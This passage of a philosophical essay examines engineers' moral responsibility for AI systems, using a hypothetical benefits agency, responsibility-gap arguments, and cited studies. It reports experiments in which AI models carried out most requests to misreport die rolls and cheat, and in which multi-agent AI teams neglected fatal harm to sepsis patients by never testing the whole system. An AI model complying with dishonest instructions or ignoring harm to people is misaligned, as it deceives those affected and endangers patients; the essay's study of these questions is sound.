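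The professional-duty view explains this better, particularly Alpern's version, which requires due care from anyone with the power to do serious harm. Due care includes checking what the filter does to honest users. Suppose it wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the 999,000 honest requests, turning away 4,995 a day to stop 600 bad ones. That is worth it if an honest user has to spend a minute rewording a request and a fraud victim would otherwise lose their savings. It might not be if most of the bad requests came from teenagers forging notes to skip gym class.

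The company's lawyers might also refuse to release the component without the filter. In that case, if the engineer doesn't build the filter, no one will misuse the component. Building it adds 400 wrongs a day, along with everything good that the component does. The engineer may still be right to build it, but can't take credit for preventing 600 wrongs that wouldn't have happened without the filter either.

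### Adapting a model for one customer

Suppose the benefits agency hires an engineer to adapt a general model to read claimants' letters. The official wants the model to treat any unclear answer as grounds for closing the claim. The model reads 5,000 letters a day and wrongly closes 200 claims.

Even with the filter, the engineer who built the imitation component contributes to twice as many wrongs as the engineer at the agency, but the engineer at the agency is much more to blame. About 4 percent of the letters lead to a wrongful closure, roughly a hundred times the filtered component's rate. More importantly, the engineer at the agency knows the customer, can read the instruction that will close the claims, and chooses the examples that teach the model to follow it. The other 4,800 letters don't justify this, because a model that asked claimants to clarify their answers could read those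 letters just as well.

Marty Wolf, Frances Grodzinsky and Keith Miller, in *On Using a Model for Downstream Responsibility*, propose a way to decide whether developers bear responsibility for a larger system that other people built with their software. Developers are more likely to bear it if their software is risky, handles sensitive data or has a special purpose. They are less likely to if the software is general-purpose or works close to the hardware, like the driver for a satellite-navigation unit that someone else puts into a bomb's targeting system. Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller admit that these features can conflict. Face-recognition software for medicine is risky, which counts towards holding its developers responsible, but the police may be able to use it too, which makes it look general-purpose.

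Wolf and colleagues think early developers are less likely to be responsible if they control who uses their software later. That makes sense if the developers used this control to supply only competent professionals. But a developer who could have turned away a dangerous customer, and didn't, seems more responsible than one who had no say. Builders of general models sometimes have a say, as Anthropic did when its Pentagon contracts ruled out two uses of its model.

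An engineer who works on a general model can also learn how a particular customer uses it. Suppose the engineer finds in the logs that one account uses the imitation component to write 300 nearly identical letters a day to people over 80, each asking for a bank transfer. By leaving the account open, the engineer would knowingly help a particular wrongdoer, even if all the other requests were honest.

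### Whether this would condemn all general-purpose work

Nearly every useful tool helps some wrongdoers. If builders were morally responsible for all the scattered misuse of what they make, it might seem that nobody could ethically make a phone, a map or a programming language, and Galliott's worry about cars would apply to most of engineering.

But someone may have to answer for a contribution without being to blame for it. Lepora and Goodin allow that an accomplice may have done the right thing on balance. A mapmaker whose maps help a few burglars find houses can justify making them, since maps also help ambulance crews and most burglars can find a house without one.

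For the engineer whose component handles a million requests a day, rough figures can help show whether it does more good than harm. Suppose each honest request saves someone five minutes, worth $20 an hour, and each serious wrong costs its victim $2,000. The 999,000 honest requests are then worth about $1.67 million a day. Without the filter, the 1,000 wrongs cost $2 million a day, which is more than the benefit. The filter reduces the wrongs to 400, costing $800,000, and the honest users it turns away lose about $8,000 worth of time, so the component then does more good than harm.

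If each honest request saved ten minutes, even the unfiltered component's benefits, at $3.33 million, would exceed its losses of $2 million. The engineer should still add the filter. People can have nearly all of those benefits without the extra 600 frauds, so the benefits can't justify them.

Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Almost a million people save a few minutes each, while 400 others lose $2,000 and never agreed to the exchange. Many people would reject that exchange if some of the victims died, however much time everyone else saved. The 0.1 percent rate may also conceal rare disasters. If one request in a million, or one a day, helped somebody make a weapon that could kill thousands, it could matter more than all the frauds. Engineers therefore need to look for the worst uses separately from the most common ones.

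Weighing benefits against harms also suits only some systems. Miller points out that people who condemn slavery don't first subtract the economic growth it produced. The ten-day rule is similar. Its purpose is to withhold money from people who are owed it, so the official can't defend it by listing what the agency did with the savings. A general-purpose model has many honest purposes, so its builders can fairly count them in its favor.

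How builders release a model affects whether they can correct a mistake in this weighing. A company that runs a model on its own computers can later add a filter or withdraw the model. If it publishes the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the company can't get them back, just as Kalashnikov's plans couldn't be taken back. Forge suggested that weapons designers should keep the copyright in their work and license it only until the threat has passed, though he admitted that this might be utopian. Widder and Wong describe open-source licences that impose ethical conditions on users, but a fraudster is unlikely to follow those conditions.

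Publishing a model's weights can still be right, since researchers can then inspect the model and a small hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. But builders who publish have to test for serious misuse before the release, because a filter they write later protects people only from users who choose to install it.

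## Learned behaviour and code written by AI

The builders of a machine-learning model can't fully predict what it will do, even when they know what it is for. Suppose the benefits agency drops the ten-day rule and asks an engineer to train a model that decides which claims to close. The official chooses the objective, which is to match clerks' past decisions. An analyst supplies 100,000 old claims, the engineer picks the tests, and a manager agrees to release the model if it matches the clerks 94 percent of the time. It passes, but months later someone notices that it closes claims from one rural district even when the forms arrive early. Post there used to be slow, so clerks had closed many claims from the district, and the model learned to treat the address itself as a reason to close a claim.

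Nobody wrote that rule and no specification contains it, so the engineer can't call it someone else's design. The engineer can still say that nobody designed it, which might seem an even better excuse.

Yet people made every decision that led to the rule. The official could have asked for a model that follows the law instead of one that copies clerks. The analyst could have asked why clerks had closed so many claims from one place. The engineer could have found the problem in an afternoon by comparing the results by district. An investigator can't ask who wrote the line of code behind a model's behaviour, because the finished model has no such line, and so has to look at who chose the objective, data, tests and release conditions.

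### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that such choices are sometimes not enough to make anyone responsible. A *responsibility gap* is a harm that it seems someone should answer for, even though no one meets the conditions for being held responsible.

Matthias starts from the usual conditions for responsibility, which are knowledge and control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so the manufacturer can't predict its behaviour and the operator can't rely on a manual. Matthias concludes that neither has enough control to be justly held responsible.

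In one of his examples, a vehicle on Mars learns which terrain is easy to cross by storing pictures of ground it has already covered. It then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, since the vehicle relied partly on experience it gained after landing. In another, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting.

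Matthias thinks the programmer has gradually changed from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". A coder writes every statement and can find and fix any error. Someone who trains a neural network can't tell from its weights what it has learned and has to infer this from tests. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, so its creator has to permit some mistakes.

The obvious reply is that whoever chose to put an unpredictable machine to work is responsible for that choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers. But he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He thinks society can't do without learning machines, since simpler programs can't handle tasks like planetary exploration and automated medical diagnosis.

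That may be true of a Mars vehicle, but the benefits agency paid claims for decades without a learning machine. It could also use one to approve claims and leave every refusal to a clerk. People who choose a riskier way to do the work when a safer one exists need a reason.

Matthias also dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But uncertainty about individual cases doesn't excuse the manager any more than it excuses the brewer who can't tell which bottles are poisoned. If tests show that the agency's model wrongly closes 2 percent of the 5,000 claims it handles each day, the manager who releases it can expect about a hundred victims a day.

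Matthias's own medical example weakens his argument. A system diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, and its programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it raise more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer did the best anyone could and can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms. It seems more accurate to say that the programmer decided which mistakes patients would suffer and had a good justification. A patient who spent a month wrongly believing they had cancer can reasonably ask for that justification, and would probably accept it.

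The responsibility gap looks larger than it is because Matthias uses "responsible" in two senses. He first describes a responsible person as either someone who should be able to explain their conduct or someone who is open to reactions such as resentment and praise, then requires control for both. Control over the outcome is a plausible requirement for blame, but Duff's blameless driver still owed the car's owner an explanation. So when a carefully tested model does something nobody could have foreseen, people are still accountable for it, even though there may be no one to blame.

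Such cases also seem rarer among systems that stop learning before release. Matthias's lift keeps adapting in the building, so no test can cover what it will do next year. If the agency's model has fixed weights, the engineer can test the same model that claimants will face. An engineer who lets it keep learning from live claims needs to keep testing it, because it will change after each test.

### Explaining what nobody understands

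Holding someone accountable achieves little if they have no explanation to give the person making the claim. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, separates three parts of responsibility: being the author of an action and liable for it, having a duty of care for some task, and owing a justification to the people one's actions affect. She thinks the debate about AI has concentrated on authorship and, to some extent, justification.

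Organisations often try to secure all three by putting a person between the model and the decision. Buddeberg welcomes this but requires that the person understand how the system works and why it proposes a decision, be able to weigh the moral and legal considerations, and have enough time. A clerk who has to confirm 400 closures in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Buddeberg adds that if nobody understands how the model reached a result, the clerk can't justify it and can at best explain why the agency uses the model.

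If a benefits agency says it uses a model because the model is usually right, that explains its policy but doesn't tell a claimant why their own rent money stopped. The agency has to apply the law to each person, so it has a strong reason not to let a model close claims on grounds that nobody can state. Engineers can explain this problem to the official who decides whether to release the model, before it goes live.

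The duty of care concerns what might happen, so it doesn't depend on having predicted a particular mistake. People can also take on responsibility for what a system does later, which is the subject of Conradie and Nagel's *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025). Davis's engineer at the guillotine took responsibility for a machine he hadn't built. The team at the agency could similarly promise, before release, to check closures by district every week and to reopen any claim the model closed without a lawful reason. They would be at fault for breaking that promise, even though nobody foresaw what the model would learn. The promise wouldn't make them blameworthy for the original unforeseen behaviour, and without the money and staff to keep it, it would be as empty as the resignation of a chief executive who admits nothing.

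Buddeberg goes further and argues, drawing on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young, that everyone shares a responsibility to examine how people develop and use AI, and to change the rules if they permit injustice. She points to the workers, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, who label training data for very low pay on short contracts. An engineer who downloads a labelled dataset didn't set these low wages but benefits from them. On Young's view, benefiting is enough to make the engineer share responsibility for changing the arrangement, without being to blame for it.

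Young includes the victims among those who share responsibility, since they know most about the injustice and have the strongest motive to end it. That is reasonable as advice about who can organise a protest, but it would be strange for the benefits engineer to tell claimants that they share responsibility. Responsibility shared by everyone also gives no one a specific task. Buddeberg doesn't intend shared responsibility to replace individual responsibility, and the engineer's own share is easy to specify because the engineer can see the training data and test results, which almost no member of the public can.

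### Engineers who direct and review

AI systems now do much of the implementing. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on October 26 to sell shares to the public. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from the prospectus that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. According to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), Claude's share rose from single digits in February 2025 to above 80 percent in May 2026.

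Suppose the benefits programmer pastes the official's specification into a coding model, reads what comes back and approves it. The programmer is still implementing the official's design, since they didn't choose the ten-day rule. But they are also in something like the official's position, because they tell the model what to build and decide whether to accept the result. It would be odd for them to say that they only made someone else's design work, when their remaining part of the job is deciding and checking.

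A programmer might point out that an AI wrote the rule, but the programmer asked for it and put it into the agency's system. If a model can't be morally responsible, it can't take over any of the blame, and the programmer has simply used a better tool to write the rule. If a model can be responsible, the programmer still commissioned the work.

It is harder to judge choices that the model makes where the specification is silent, such as when the ten days begin. A programmer who reads the relevant line and approves it has made that choice their own. Approving it unread is a decision to release code that affects people's income without looking at it, but not a decision about when the ten days begin.

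Engineers may not have time to read code carefully at this pace. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, which would take more than eleven hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Managers who set such a pace share the blame for what reviewers miss. But the engineer doesn't need to read every line equally carefully. Perhaps thirty of the 4,500 determine who gets paid, and the engineer can ask the model to point them out and to list every assumption it made that the specification didn't cover. The list may be incomplete, so the engineer should also test a few claims by hand. An engineer who does all this and still misses a choice hidden in the code has a good excuse.

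AI is also taking over some of the decisions that come before the code. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reports that Claude does 26 percent of the tasks in developing Anthropic's new models, up from none in February. If an AI system picks the training data or designs the tests, the engineers can't claim those choices as their own careful work. They would still have chosen to let the system make those choices, and somebody would still have approved the release.

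### Replacing people who might refuse

An official who needs a programmer has to find one willing to do the work. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what changes when people give the work to a machine instead. Most of them used a task in which people see ten rolls of a die and report the numbers. They earn one cent per point reported, so reporting a six for every roll earns the most.

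In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95 percent |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75 percent |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50 percent |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 percent |

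More people asked for cheating when they could state it less precisely. The researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as cheating, so the last figure may include some people who just thought a middle setting sounded sensible. But the pattern held when the researchers relabelled the dial, and again in a second study where people could choose whether to delegate. This gives the official another reason to ask for "lower spending" and let a model find the ten-day rule, because then neither the official nor the engineer would have to write down that the agency should cheat people.

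A third study compared how people and AI models responded to instructions. The researchers asked 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary language, then gave these to 975 other people and four AI models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. A fourth study used a pretend tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, although they were paid to follow instructions, while the models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent.

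These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers could also make the old ones refuse more often by ending the request with a sentence that expressly forbade misreporting. A general reminder about honesty had less effect. But an express ban doesn't help much if the official who writes the request doesn't want to forbid misreporting.

If a dishonest plan needs five employees, and each independently has a 40 percent chance of going along with it, the chance that all five comply is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If they are replaced with five models that each comply 95 percent of the time, the chance rises to 77 percent. Real employees fear for their jobs and influence one another, so 1 percent is much too low for an ordinary agency. But even a small chance of refusal gives a dishonest official reason to worry.

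Arendt thought leaders could accomplish nothing without other people's support, but an official with a compliant coding model needs less of it. There is no longer a programmer who might ask the post room how long the forms take, or later go to an inspector. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, but records of conversations with a model only help if somebody outside the official's control can read them.

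People were never a reliable safeguard. In Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 subjects obeyed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum voltage. A model trained to refuse could do better, because every copy in every agency would refuse the same request, and an official couldn't get round it by asking another copy. But that would also give the company that trains the model something close to the veto Florman feared. The company could block a cruel rule in fifty agencies at once, and it could just as easily block a lawful rule that its staff disliked.

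Customers can choose between models, however, and they may not choose one that refuses unethical requests. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An engineer who chooses a coding model for the agency because it never refuses a request is responsible for that choice.

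### When the implementers are a team of AI agents

Engineers increasingly divide work among several AI agents, and the agents can behave like employees who think a problem is somebody else's responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager split the work among eight coders. The study used five of Anthropic's models, with the same model for every agent in a team.

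In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to $1,445 even if the software treated nobody else. The agents had to decide whether to exceed the budget or let more patients die.

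With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams built software that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's did, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. Two other models had gaps of around 35 points, and the two least capable had gaps of 5 points or less. But capability didn't consistently predict the gap. On the task of building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

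The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated gap on the sepsis task, averaged across models, from 24 points to 4. But for the recommender, they consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

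Each coder's behaviour had a sensible reason. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work can cause damage too. But if all eight coders keep to their own modules, perhaps none of them will ever run the whole program on a patient.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably fix this, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write a document stating what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to give one coder the job of making sure it did, with permission to change any file. Thompson recommended much the same for human organisations when he proposed appointing overseers.

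These results come from only one company's models. The sepsis software also had a decent purpose, so the results are better evidence about neglected dangers than about wrongful ends. The researchers also asked teams to write consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or lend on predatory terms. With one older model, Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's.

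Nine programmers who neglect the same danger can each be to blame, but if nine AI agents neglect it and none of them can bear moral responsibility, only people can be to blame, starting with whoever set up the team. An engineer who splits a benefits system among eight agents and assigns none of them to check what happens to claimants has made a design decision, even if the engineer wrote none of the code.

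### Instructed and facilitated harm

Anthropic has published its view of when an AI implementer should refuse. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. According to Lawfare, it was released on January 21, 2026, and its values take priority over other instructions from Anthropic or a user. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and write that by helpfulness they don't mean "naive instruction-following". They rank ethical behaviour above helpfulness if the two conflict.

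*Avoiding harm*, a chapter in an unofficial online copy of the constitution, contains the passage most relevant to implementers. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. It says that Claude should generally meet a higher standard in what it does without instructions than in what someone explicitly asks for, and that harm Claude causes directly is generally worse than harm it facilitates through a third party's free actions. These two distinctions give four kinds of case at the benefits agency.

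| | Facilitated harm | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructed** | Claude writes the ten-day rule the official asked for, and the agency uses it | Claude closes a valid claim on the official's order |
| **Uninstructed** | Claude chooses to start the ten days before the letter goes out, and the agency uses the code | Claude closes a claim because of a misspelt name, though nobody told it to |

This treats the implementer's defence as a mitigating factor, since instructions lower the standard without removing it. Lepora and Goodin similarly hold that human accomplices usually bear less blame than the principal but still have to justify helping. The distinction between instructed and uninstructed acts also resembles the one between accomplices and authors.

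Other accounts of complicity fit less well. Bazargan-Forward and Blomberg deny that another person's free act changes the basis of responsibility, so they would want a further reason for treating facilitated harm more leniently. One possible reason is that Claude usually has less information about what a user will do than about what it is doing itself, and many people who ask for the same thing have honest purposes. That reason no longer applies if the official explains in the request that the deadline is meant to catch people whose post is slow. On Kutz's account, following an instruction can even count against someone, because it makes them a participant in a shared project.

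These accounts are about people, and it is unclear whether they apply to Claude. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers in the debate think AI systems can't bear responsibility, because they lack freedom, the right kind of intentions and the ability to act for reasons. Buddeberg and Molnár-Gábor (2026), in *Introduction*, likewise leave responsibility with human actors. Askell and Carlsmith are unsure whether Claude has any moral status, and moral status wouldn't be enough for responsibility, since babies have it but aren't responsible for what they do.

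Even if Claude is responsible for nothing, the standards matter because people at Anthropic chose them. By setting a lower standard for harm that Claude is instructed to do or helps others do, they make it more likely that Claude will write rules like the official's, and they owe an explanation. They have a reasonable one, since a model that refused every request someone might misuse would be nearly useless. The contractor comparison is less reassuring, because safety codes cover whether a prison will collapse but not whether the people inside should be there, and the ten-day rule breaks no safety code.

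A refusal by Claude would also change the engineer's position. Suppose the engineer pastes in the specification, and Claude declines to write the ten-day rule because it would stop payments that people are legally owed. If the engineer thinks Claude is wrong, they can check with the post room. But if they just give the same request to another model, they can no longer claim that nobody raised the problem.
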